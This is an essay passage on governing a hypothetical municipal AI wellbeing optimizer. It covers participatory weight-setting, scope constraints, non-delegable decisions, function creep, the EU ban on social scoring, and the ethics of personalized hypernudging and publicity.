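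*Demokraattinen tekoäly Suomessa* (Härkönen, Hantula and Aalto 2026) explains how the organisers turned the votes into rules. The organisers kept a statement only if at least a quarter of each group had voted on it and at least 60 per cent of the voters in each group had voted the same way. This left 61 statements. Experts then drafted the rules with the help of ChatGPT, although many statements were too general to guide a language model.

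The organisers chose a filter that gave some people more weight than others, though they did not set out to do so. Both groups had to agree, so the smaller one could block a statement as easily as the larger, which gave each AI-positive participant more than four times the blocking power of a cautious one. The 1,762 people the software had not placed in either group had no effect on the test. The people who picked the 60 per cent rule were making a political choice, though there are good reasons to protect a minority this way, and the city might want the same protection for group B.

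The filter also removed the questions on which people needed a decision. One discarded statement would have allowed AI to support decisions in child protection. Härkönen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can exaggerate consensus, and they recommend studying the disputed statements separately. If the city used the same test, a proposal to give group B a weight of 1.5 would fail if most of group A opposed it, and a proposal to keep equal weights would fail if most of group B did. The engineers would then have to choose the weight, because the system would still need one.

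The organisers of Sitra's discussion mailed invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen people, but Sitra did not aim for a representative sample. More than a thousand participants cast only one vote each, and nobody had to prove who they were. Yet Reaktor's *Finns want AI in public services to be transparent, European, and human-led* (2026) includes sample instructions that begin by telling a language model to follow principles that reflect "the views of the majority of Finns". The discussion can't support that claim. People who stay away from such a process can bias any weights derived from it.

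In the cautious group, 92 per cent disagreed that AI was advanced enough to make decisions that are right for a person's wellbeing. Even in the positive group, more people disagreed (42 per cent) than agreed (35 per cent). A city that wants residents to help set a wellbeing optimizer's weights might first find that they don't want the system.

### When participation authorizes and when it advises

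The preface to the Finnish memorandum states that the findings do not as such guide decision-making. The discussion was therefore advice, however many people took part. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for such differences, which they call the Democracy Levels. It runs from a single authority that decides alone to a democratic system that also controls its own procedures. Applied to group B's weight, the levels would look like this:

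| Level | What the democratic process does | Example in the city |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The director of services picks a weight |
| L1 | Informs the authority | An assembly asks for "more priority for group B", and the director interprets this |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | The assembly names 1.5, and the director needs a stated ground to change it |
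| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The weight of 1.5 goes into the objective if it is lawful and feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions, and binds | A new assembly meets whenever the gap between the groups passes 2.6 points |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Residents' institutions can change the 2.6-point trigger |

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation may bind itself to a poor decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process. The anonymous Finnish discussion would have been a risky basis for binding rules. Since a level can apply for a limited time, the city could reduce the danger by making a weight binding for only two years.

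The scale measures how much power has moved away from the authority, so what a low level means depends on who that authority is. If an elected council receives an assembly's advice, debates it and votes for a weight of 1.5, the assembly has only advised, but the council's vote gives the weight democratic authorization. If a platform consults its users and then picks the weight itself, nobody has authorized it. Moving to L3 would give the users' decision force, but the platform would still have chosen which users to ask and what to ask them.

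Two national assemblies show how much depends on what happens after an assembly makes its recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional restrictions on abortion. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter". When the convention produced 149 proposals in 2020, he immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened others. Both assemblies turned out to be advisory, but the French members had been given reason to think their role went further.

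Some political theorists would let an assembly decide by itself. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore argues that people chosen by lot can represent the public as legitimately as elected politicians, since everyone has an equal chance of selection. Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that members who change their minds during deliberation no longer think as the public does, and that asking everyone else to follow them amounts to asking for blind deference. Lafont's objection seems strong when the assembly is setting a weight. An assembly that raised a weight from 1 to 1.5 after hearing from group B would have reasons that most of group A had never heard, so a council vote or a referendum should follow.

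Some residents will lose no matter who decides. Political scientists call the losers' willingness to accept the outcome as legitimate *losers' consent*, and Fulay and colleagues tested whether software could strengthen it. They had 181 American crowd-workers vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. Some first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system. Some saw a display of other participants' predicted positions and could listen to recordings of them describing their lives. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them.

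The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose less, by 0.34, and the evidence for that increase was weaker. People understood their opponents better, but their support for the policies themselves did not measurably change.

The interview made people feel more heard but otherwise did little for their trust. It also appeared to weaken the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. The researchers suggest that these participants had invested more in the process and were more resentful when they lost. If so, a city that asks residents for a lot of effort should expect more anger when it disregards them. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may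 tire people of taking part. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* reports that participation is often disconnected from the decisions it was meant to inform.

The experiment also shows why consent of this kind can't replace authorization. The researchers had fixed the results in advance and chosen the displayed profiles to match, so participants came to trust a decision that no vote had produced. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but a city could use the same display to make group B's residents feel better about weights that nobody had the authority to set.

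## Limits on what the system may do

Weights determine how the optimizer compares one person's gain with another's loss, but they do not rule out any loss. Suppose the city's software finds a third package, V. Package V ends the home care that the council has guaranteed to 500 people who can't wash or dress without help, and spends the money on services for everyone else. Over a year, each of the 500 loses two points of life satisfaction, a total of 1,000 WELLBYs, while the other residents gain a total of 10,500. With equal weights, V scores 9,500 and package X scores 8,000, so the system picks V.

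A council that finds this unacceptable could impose a *scope constraint*, a limit on the domains, levers or data the optimizer may use that holds even when breaking it would raise the score. It could also limit how strongly the system optimizes for a higher score.

| What the council limits | Example of a rule | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The system may not act on marriage, religion or voting | Discouraging marriages that the model expects to fail |
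| Levers | It may not change who receives guaranteed home care, or how much | Package V |
| Data | It may use survey answers and service records, but not medical or police files | Ranking residents by their illnesses or arrests |
| Degree of optimization | It stops once every district reaches an agreed level | Stripping unmeasured services for ever smaller gains |

The council has to consider separately which data the system may read and which services it may change, because limiting one doesn't limit the other. For example, a system with no access to medical files could still cut home care. The council has to record both limits in the mandate.

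### Constraints and heavy weights

The council might try to protect the 500 by counting their losses k times. Package V would then score 10,500 − 1,000k. If k is 3, V scores 7,500 and X wins. But next year the software may find a version of V that gives the rest of the city 12,000 WELLBYs. That version would score 9,000 even with the triple weight, and the 500 would lose their care.

A constraint avoids this by removing some packages before the comparison starts. Let c(p) be the number of people from whom package p withdraws guaranteed care. The system must then:

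Maximize W(p) among the packages for which c(p) = 0.

The size of V's gain no longer matters, because the system never compares V with X.

In principle, a large enough penalty could protect people as well as a constraint does, but unlike a constraint, it might need recalculating when the time horizon changes. Satisfaction can't exceed 10, so 100,000 people with an average of 7.0 can gain at most 300,000 WELLBYs in a year compared with leaving things as they are. A penalty larger than that for each person who loses care would always outweigh the gain. But if the engineers later lengthened the time horizon to two years, the largest possible gain would double, and the old penalty might no longer be enough to prevent the system from withdrawing one person's care.

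A guarantee of home care needs careful wording. "Nobody may ever miss a care visit" would exclude every package, because carers fall ill. "The system may not withdraw care" would still let it cut visits from an hour to ten minutes or tighten the eligibility test. An optimizer is likely to find such gaps, because the highest-scoring packages that satisfy a rule often only just satisfy it. The guarantee would have to specify eligibility, hours and quality, and writing it would take someone who knows home care as well as someone who knows the software.

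### Who may decide to pay for the guarantee

X is the best package that respects the guarantee, so the city forgoes 1,500 WELLBYs a year to protect the right to home care. At the Treasury's price, that is £19.5 million, or £39,000 for each person protected. Spread over all 100,000 residents, it is 0.015 points each. Economists call this the shadow price of the constraint, meaning the amount the score would rise if the constraint were lifted.

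The software can calculate how much residents in general lose if the city keeps a guarantee, but that doesn't settle whether the city should keep it. The council has standing to decide because it represents those residents. The contractor doesn't, since it neither made the guarantee nor answers to the people who rely on it. If the guarantee comes from national law, only parliament can withdraw it, however large the loss.

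Withdrawing the guarantee is harder to justify than keeping it, because withdrawal would take a great deal from 500 people whom the rest of the city outnumbers by 199 to 1, while the guarantee takes only a little from everyone, and everyone has a vote. Before withdrawing it, a council should at least have to hear from the people affected, say what care would replace what they lost, and vote openly on that specific question. The council could reasonably consider the shadow price when it made its budget, and might well reconsider the guarantee if the price rose to 50,000 WELLBYs. The constraint would still have served its purpose of preventing the software from making the decision for councillors.

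### Philosophical grounds for constraints

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) supports limiting the domains in which a system may act. Mill held that society may use compulsion against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. On this view, a city may not push a resident to leave her religion even if doing so would make her more satisfied. The principle helps less with V, because the home care budget concerns how people share costs, not how one person runs her own life.

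In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls ranked basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, ahead of economic gains. The ranking is lexical, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. No increase in income can compensate for the loss of a basic liberty, which society may restrict only for the sake of liberty. Rawls did not list home care among these liberties. But in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he allowed that meeting basic needs might come before them, at least as far as people need this to use their rights, and someone who can't get out of bed without help has such a need.

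Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as *side constraints* rather than as a goal of minimizing violations. Suppose that breaking the guarantee to 500 people would stop a neighbouring city from breaking the same promise to 600. A system that minimized broken promises would break the guarantee, while one under a side constraint would keep it. Nozick's reason was that people live separate lives, so no single person bears the loss of 1,000 WELLBYs and enjoys the 10,500 in return. He would not have defended the home care, since he thought that taxing people to fund such services violated *their* rights. The city can still adopt side constraints without accepting his list of rights.

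Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) bears most directly on the use of data. Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, such as medical care by need and public office by merit. Injustice arises when success in one sphere brings advantage in all the others. A single wellbeing score makes this injustice easy to commit. If a resident tells her doctor about her drinking, that information could affect her place in the housing queue simply because it improves the prediction.

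These philosophers disagree about which things should not be traded, so the city can't take an agreed list from their books. Their arguments still show why the city might need such a list, and why a resident could object to V without disputing any of its numbers.

### The welfarist objection

A welfarist, who holds that only wellbeing matters in the end, will reply that rights are useful only because they make lives go better. If V really produces 1,500 more WELLBYs than X, insisting on the guarantee makes people worse off for the sake of a rule, and some of them may be poorer than the 500 people the guarantee protects.

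One answer accepts the premise but questions the estimate. Package V looks better because each of the other 99,500 residents is expected to gain about 0.105 points. If the true gain were 0.09, V would produce 7,955 WELLBYs and X would be the better choice. The city's surveys can barely detect a change of 0.10, so they could not distinguish a gain of 0.105 from one of 0.09. The problem gets worse when the system compares many packages, because the one with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

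People also benefit from a guarantee before they use it. If 10,000 older residents who expect to need care each lost 0.15 points from worry, V's whole advantage would disappear. A welfarist can therefore support firm constraints as a matter of policy. Mill, a utilitarian, defended liberty on grounds of utility, which he understood broadly enough to include people's development over a lifetime.

This answer makes the right depend on weak forecasts. With a perfect model that also counted the worry, the welfarist would have to choose V. The deeper disagreement is about what the council owes the 500. It made them a promise, and they arranged their lives around it, perhaps turning down a place in a nursing home. Most people think such a promise gives them a claim against the city that a small benefit to many strangers does not cancel. The welfarist has to explain this belief as merely a useful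 habit. A rights theorist has to say what happens when respecting the right would be catastrophic, a question Nozick deliberately left open. When forecasts are as uncertain as the city's, both have good reason to bar the software from choosing V. They would still disagree about when the council should give up the guarantee.

### Aiming for enough instead of the most

Limiting the degree of optimization usually means aiming for "enough" instead of "as much as possible". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether some have more than others. A *sufficiency target* applies this idea by having the optimizer bring everyone above a floor, such as 5 on the life-satisfaction scale, and then stop. The council can decide what to do with any money left over.

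Stopping once a service is adequate can leave time for other work. In the earlier helpline example, a system told to make the service adequate could have stopped well before it used up the time for home visits.

However, how the city counts people below the floor makes a large difference. Suppose 1,000 residents are at 4.9 and another 1,000 are at 2.0. One programme would raise the first group by 0.1 points, and another would raise the second group by 2 points.

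| Target | Programme for people at 4.9 | Programme for people at 2.0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people below 5 | 1,000 fewer | No change | First |
| Smallest total shortfall below 5 | Falls by 100 points | Falls by 2,000 points | Second |

The first target rewards the city for helping people who are almost at the floor and neglecting those far beneath it. Measuring the total shortfall corrects this, but neither target measures changes above the floor. If 50,000 people fell from 9 to 6, the score would not change. Such a fall illustrates Paula Casal's objection in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) that inequalities above a floor can still matter.

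Some residents may also remain below 5 whatever the city does, for instance because of chronic pain. A system that gives the floor absolute priority would then never reach its stopping point and could spend the whole budget on tiny improvements for them. Somebody also has to choose the floor, and research can't establish that 5 is enough and 4.5 is not.

A floor might not protect home care either. If the 500 people started at 7, package V would leave them at 5, which is still acceptable under the target. A sufficiency target gives the system less reason to look for packages like V, but it doesn't prevent the system from choosing them.

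### The non-delegable core

Some limits concern who makes a decision, regardless of what is decided. American law already has a version of this idea, since Congress may give an agency power only along with an "intelligible principle" to guide it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) proposes that governments likewise delegate to AI only for specific purposes and mark some areas as non-delegable.

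Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that some decisions form a "non-delegable core". These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or call for moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. A human being must be present in the act of making them, and supervising from a distance or checking the results afterwards is not enough. The argument rests on accountability and doesn't assume that people decide better than software. Somebody must bear responsibility for the decision, and the public must be able to sanction, remove or overrule that person. In their view, authority has to answer to people with rights, and an aggregate metric can't substitute for those people.

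Engin and colleagues consider three objections:

- People write the rules, so decisions under the rules are human decisions. They answer that the core consists of cases where rules written beforehand run out.
- A second AI system could oversee the first. They answer that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in anyone who can be responsible.
- Software can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but answer that it improves the decision without providing anyone to answer for it.

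The last reply is right about responsibility, but if officials are less consistent than the software, some people will get worse decisions so that everyone has someone to hold to account. Having an official involved also guarantees little, because officials find a system harder to second-guess as it improves, and they start to defer to it. Engin and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

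Package V would fall within the non-delegable core on at least two grounds. Ending someone's home care may force an irreversible move into an institution, and it requires a moral judgement about a promise. People would therefore have to make the choice and answer for it, but they could still choose V, which a constraint on the council would forbid. A bus timetable normally meets none of the four tests. Much of social care lies between these cases, and Engin and colleagues leave others to draw the boundary in welfare. "Moral judgement" could cover nearly everything a care worker does, so a council would need a more precise list.

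Small decisions can also add up. Choosing X for one week widens the gap between groups A and B by about 0.002 points, which is too little to need a councillor's attention. Choosing it every week for ten years would widen the gap by about one point if the gains accumulated. Engin and colleagues therefore add an aggregate level, at which an institution with the power to correct the pattern must monitor it continuously. They define this level mainly by harm to public knowledge and democracy, and give the ranking of online content as an example, but their warning about accumulated effects also applies to welfare systems that repeatedly disadvantage the same group.

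### Function creep

Limits can also fail because the system's purpose changes. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension, but together they produce a different kind of system.

Singapore's COVID-19 programme TraceTogether shows how this can happen. The programme used phones and tokens to record who had been close to whom. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data would serve "purely for contact tracing. Period.", according to the news site Vulcan Post. On 4 January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether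 Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan conceded that he had not thought of the Code when he spoke earlier (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). By then 78 per cent of residents were taking part. The police had used the data once, in a murder investigation, according to Malay Mail (2021).

The software had fairly strong protections. It did not collect GPS locations, it stored encrypted records on each person's own device, and it deleted them after 25 days. The government had also published the code. But an expert who read every line would not have discovered the police power, because it came from a law unrelated to the app.

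*Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the government's response, a bill that restricted the data to contact tracing and to investigations of seven categories of serious offence, such as terrorism and kidnapping. These limits would override any other written law, and officials who misused the data could face a fine of up to $20,000, two years in prison, or both. The bill narrowed police access considerably, but it also confirmed that the data could be used in criminal investigations, which the original promise had ruled out.

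A legal limit still depends on officials obeying it. In the United States, the health department gave deportation officers access to personal data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A federal judge then limited the data the department could share from 22 states to basic details of immigrants living in the country illegally (The Independent, *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*). Court filings later showed that officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with the immigration agency ICE, which passed it to the analytics firm Palantir (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*).

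The city's surveys would reveal who is lonely, anxious or out of work, which could interest the police and the benefits office. Rules on using the answers would therefore have to bind every public body, not only the optimizer's operators, and require the city to delete answers once it no longer needed them. According to an essay published by the AI Now Institute, function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems work. The city's own engineers would have a constant reason to expand the optimizer, since one more dataset usually improves the predictions. A list of permitted data that only the council can extend would prevent this better than a list of forbidden data that somebody has to keep up to date.

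### The EU ban on social scoring

The European Union has written one limit of this kind into law. Article 5 of its AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including social scoring and some manipulative techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the social-scoring ban applies when three conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it.
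2. The system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or to both.

The ban on social scoring covers both governments and companies. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and its enforcement provisions since 2 August 2025. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that a July 2026 amendment to the Act added two bans on AI-generated sexual material, which apply from 2 December 2026. Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action over social scoring when it described the ban. Denmark's digital agency has since completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, according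 to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

The European Commission's guidelines list as prohibited some practices close to what a wellbeing optimizer might do. A welfare agency may not estimate fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or a claimant's social media activity, and a job agency may not score unemployed people using unrelated information about their health or marriage. The ban still applies when a human makes the decision, if the score plays a significant enough part in it. Unfavourable treatment can mean only that a person fares worse than others, without any proven harm. Lawful scoring for a specific purpose with relevant data, such as a credit check, remains allowed.

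A European city would be at serious risk of breaking the law if it predicted each resident's satisfaction from library visits, unpaid bills and friendships, and then used the prediction to move some residents down the housing queue. This is close to what Walzer opposed, which was letting a person's standing in one sphere of life determine their treatment in another. A system that only compared service packages using district averages would probably be legal, because it would not score individuals in order to treat them worse in an unrelated part of life.

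By the same reasoning, the ban would probably not stop package V. The city could choose V using only home care records and total costs, without giving anyone a social score. The 500 would have to rely on the council's guarantee to keep their care, and on the constraint that stopped the optimizer from overriding that guarantee.

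## Hypernudging and the publicity condition

So far the optimizer has changed services, such as clinics, home visits and home care. If the council also let it message residents, it could try to change what they do. It might raise life satisfaction by getting people to sleep more, drink less or join a choir, without forbidding anything or paying anyone.

### From nudges to hypernudges

Thaler and Sunstein named this kind of influence in *Nudge* (2008). A *nudge* is any feature of how someone presents a choice that predictably changes people's behaviour without removing an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Their standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake so that more customers take fruit.

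A cafeteria that nudges people toward fruit puts it in the same place for every customer. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Yeung (2017) describes software that rearranges the options for each person. A *hypernudge* uses data about an individual to steer their choices, and the software continuously revises it as people respond. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows down every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas the app works out a new route for each driver as soon as that driver ignores an instruction.

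In the city, the system might act on a retired widower in this way:

1. The city collects data showing that he has stopped taking the bus at weekends and that he gave his life a 5 in last month's survey.
2. A model predicts, from residents with similar records, a 70 per cent chance that he will feel lonely on Sunday evening.
3. At six o'clock on Sunday the system texts him that his neighbours are having lunch at the community centre on Tuesday, and offers to keep him a seat.
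4. He reads the text and doesn't reply.
5. The system tries a different wording on Wednesday. It also lowers its estimate of how well the Sunday version works on people like him.

His silence can affect more than his own next message because, as Yeung notes, the operator can store such responses for other purposes and combine them with everyone else's to adjust what the whole population sees.

Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, argues that personalization alone is not new. Some American school districts texted students different reminders depending on how far they had got with a financial aid application, which took only a short computer script. For Mills, a hypernudge is a whole system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. When someone resists, the system keeps nudging them, and often they can stop it only by leaving the service. By contrast, a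 speed hump has no further effect on a driver who ignores it, and officials don't go back to people who decline to be organ donors and ask for just their kidneys.

Under this definition, a system could fail Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that nudges be easy to avoid even though every message in it passes. Each text to the widower is easy to ignore, so each one counts as a nudge. Ignoring a new one every few days for years is more tiring, and Mills calls this the burden of avoidance.

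### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum distinguish the ways of influencing a decision in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Applied to the widower, their distinctions look like this:

| Influence | What the city does | The widower's position |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives him reasons to go to the lunch, or offers it free | He weighs the reasons or the offer and decides |
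| Coercion | Threatens to end his home care unless he goes | He understands his situation but has no acceptable alternative |
| Manipulation | Waits for an evening when he is probably low, and conceals this | He decides without knowing what is influencing him |

Someone who faces a threat still makes a conscious decision, however bad the options are. Manipulation interferes with the decision itself, which is why people who discover it feel like puppets. On this account, the essential feature of manipulation is that the influence is hidden. Manipulation is more effective when it targets people individually and exploits their weaknesses, and a hypernudge can easily do both. A nutrition label is a nudge but not manipulation, because shoppers understand why it is there.

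Other philosophers think manipulation can be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and his co-authors answer that a person who recognizes a guilt trip can take it into account like any other pressure. This dispute hardly affects the widower's case, since he can't see why the text arrived when it did.

The further requirement that someone must intend the influence to be hidden is more problematic. Suppose no official asked for messages on lonely evenings, but the software tried many sending times and kept the ones that worked, which were the evenings when people felt worst. There would be no manipulator, at least until an official noticed the pattern and left it in place. A city could therefore avoid the charge of manipulation by not checking when the software sent messages. A test of what the city could openly defend is more useful here because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

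### Kant, Sidgwick and Rawls on publicity

The *publicity condition* requires that people who use a form of influence be able to declare it openly and defend it to those it affects. Immanuel Kant gave an early version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's test is only negative, so a principle that passes may still be wrong. The test also allows some secrecy. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can publicly defend a rule that permits surprise raids. Kant's examples are less helpful, because they concern whether announcing a plan would defeat it. A ruler nobody can resist could announce almost any plan and still carry it out, and a city whose messages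 nobody could escape would pass for the same reason. It is therefore better to ask whether a reasonable public could accept the principle.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. In one of his examples, an occasional lie might do good, but people would become less reluctant to lie if everyone learned that such lies were permissible.

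Optimization can favor secrecy for a similar reason. If the Sunday text brings more people to lunch when they don't know why it was sent, hiding its purpose produces a higher score. The formula for W doesn't count openness as a benefit, so the council would have to add publicity as a constraint, as it did with the guarantee of home care.

John Rawls's publicity condition is more demanding than Kant's. Under what the encyclopedia calls his doctrine of public rules, everyone must know the principles of justice and know that everyone else knows them. People must also be able to work out what the principles require and check, at least in general, whether others comply. Rawls used this requirement to argue against principles that distribute welfare, because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough for citizens to apply such principles.

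His argument is a challenge to the city's whole objective, not only to its messages. The system acts on thousands of predictions that residents can't check, such as that one man will be lonely on Sunday. A defender could reply that anyone can look up the published average for life satisfaction, but that average doesn't let residents check the individual predictions.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Rawls demands too much. In his example, a couple ought to share housework fairly even if no outsider could tell whether the husband's backache is a good excuse, and good-faith effort seems to be enough. The example is convincing for a marriage but less so for a public body that can message 100,000 people and is trying to raise a score, because residents have less reason to trust its good faith.

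Thaler and Sunstein adopted a simpler version of the publicity condition, which they credit to Rawls. Under it, a government must reject any policy that it could not, or would not, justify openly to the people it governs. They defend the condition on moral grounds and also on the practical ground that a government would be embarrassed if an indefensible policy were disclosed.

*Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that a nudge may be unacceptable even if it meets this principle. One weakness of the principle is that, in the city, the director of services would judge whether she could defend the messages, and she also answers for the score. She might sincerely believe that residents would approve without ever finding out whether they would.

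### Disclosing the policy and detecting the message

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A government can disclose the *type* of influence it uses, such as by announcing that it will fight obesity with subliminal images. It can also make each *token*, or individual instance, detectable. Viewers who knew about the subliminal images policy still couldn't tell when a picture of happy carrot-eaters had flashed past, so they also couldn't tell if the government used the same technique to promote the governing party.

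The cafeteria is different because an attentive customer can see where the fruit is. For Bovens, it is enough that anyone who is watchful could, in principle, unmask each instance of a nudge. He does not insist on a sign next to the counter, since he thinks these techniques work best when people don't notice them. The ability to unmask nudges gives some protection to people who never wanted the government to nudge them, even if most voters did.

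Suppose the city publishes the statement "We use data to time messages that help residents stay connected." This discloses the type of influence, and many residents would probably approve. The widower still sees only a friendly text. He would have to notice that the texts follow his moods to detect the influence.

He might have trouble telling this from coincidence. If he feels lonely on three evenings in seven and the city texted him on one random evening a week, the chance of three texts in a row arriving on lonely evenings would be:

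(3/7)³ ≈ 0.08

If everyone in the city were in his position, about 7,900 people would see this pattern by chance. Comparing phones with a neighbour wouldn't help much, because the neighbour gets different texts at different times and neither of them knows what the model predicts. In the cafeteria, one observant customer can point out the fruit to everybody, but residents who get personalized texts have no shared display to examine.

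It may also be hard to find an official who knows what the city is doing. With 20 wordings, 14 sending times a week and five activities, the system can choose from 1,400 versions. Officials might approve every wording without deciding that lonely people should get a particular one on Sunday night. If a language model writes the texts, officials may not have seen the words at all. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* counts a nudge as non-transparent if the people it affects can't reconstruct who is behind it, what they intend, or how it works. The widower knows that the city sent the text and can guess that it wants him at the lunch. He can't reconstruct how the text is meant to influence him, and possibly nobody at the city could tell him.

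Sunstein maintains that nudges are generally transparent and preserve freedom of choice. This is plausible for his examples, such as reminders, warnings and GPS directions, but not for a reminder whose timing depends on a secret prediction. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge may be easy to resist without being transparent. The widower can decline lunch whether or not he knows why the city asked. His freedom to refuse counts in the city's favour, but it is not a reason to conceal the prediction.

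Critics also worry that nudges give governments a power that citizens can't control. Schmidt replies in *Power to Nudge* that public nudging need not have this effect if governments do it properly. The city could give an outside auditor a log of every prediction, message and sending time, and the auditor could find patterns that no resident can see. This would be a real check, but Bovens wanted ordinary people to be able to unmask an influence without relying on watchdogs with special equipment.

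The city could meet his standard more directly by adding a line to the text: "We sent this today because your records suggest that you may be lonely." Many recipients would find that intrusive. If officials were embarrassed to include it, that would suggest they couldn't defend the practice.

### Consent and people who like being alone

The lunch invitation may suit the widower. Bovens is less worried by nudges that help people do what they already want, such as seeing friends when they keep putting it off. But another man with the same bus records and survey answer might enjoy his Sundays alone. The text would steer him away from how he prefers to spend the day, and if he ignored it, the system would try again.

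The city could distinguish the two men by asking each resident in advance, "Would you like us to contact you when you seem isolated?" Bovens finds little to object to when people choose to be nudged. Someone who said yes would also know what later messages were for, even if he couldn't say why one came on a particular evening.

Yeung doubts that consent can justify hypernudging, but she is criticizing the kind of consent that online services usually obtain. She cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies one meets online would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that agreeing to share data doesn't mean agreeing to be deceived. When Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether emotions spread between users, it claimed that they had consented by accepting its terms of service, though few could have expected such an experiment. A separate question about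 loneliness avoids most of these faults, provided the city treats no answer as a refusal.

### Experiments on disclosed nudges

Experiments suggest that the fear of disclosure destroying a nudge's effect is exaggerated, at least for simple nudges. If disclosure did destroy the effect, the city would have to choose between disclosing a nudge and having it work.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether a default, or preselected option, still influences people who are told about it. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatment a person would want if too ill to say so. Some learned about the form's default before they chose, while others learned afterwards and could revise their answers. The default still influenced decisions in both cases.

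*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment with real money in which a default raised participants' contributions to reducing carbon emissions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect, but a laboratory experiment can easily miss a modest change.

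A field experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues, *Nudging healthy food choices* (2016), resembled Bovens's cafeteria example. Snack shops at a Dutch railway station moved healthier products next to the till, and one put up a sign explaining why. Sales of these products were higher with the nudge, and the sign made no detectable difference.

Bovens's claim that nudges work best in the dark looks too strong for defaults and shop displays. People may accept a default because it saves effort or because they take it as a recommendation, and both reasons still apply when the default is disclosed. A text message timed to a low mood might work differently. Mills cites several findings that transparent nudges still work, but as of 2022 knew of no study that had tested a transparent hypernudge.

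### AI persuasion and the value of personalization

Experiments with language models resemble the city's messages more closely, although most study political opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would come to agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human without them. If the two were otherwise evenly matched, GPT-4 would be more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time.

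The figure combines the effect of personalization with the difference between a human and a machine, so it doesn't show what personalization alone added. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 161 per cent. Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over people.

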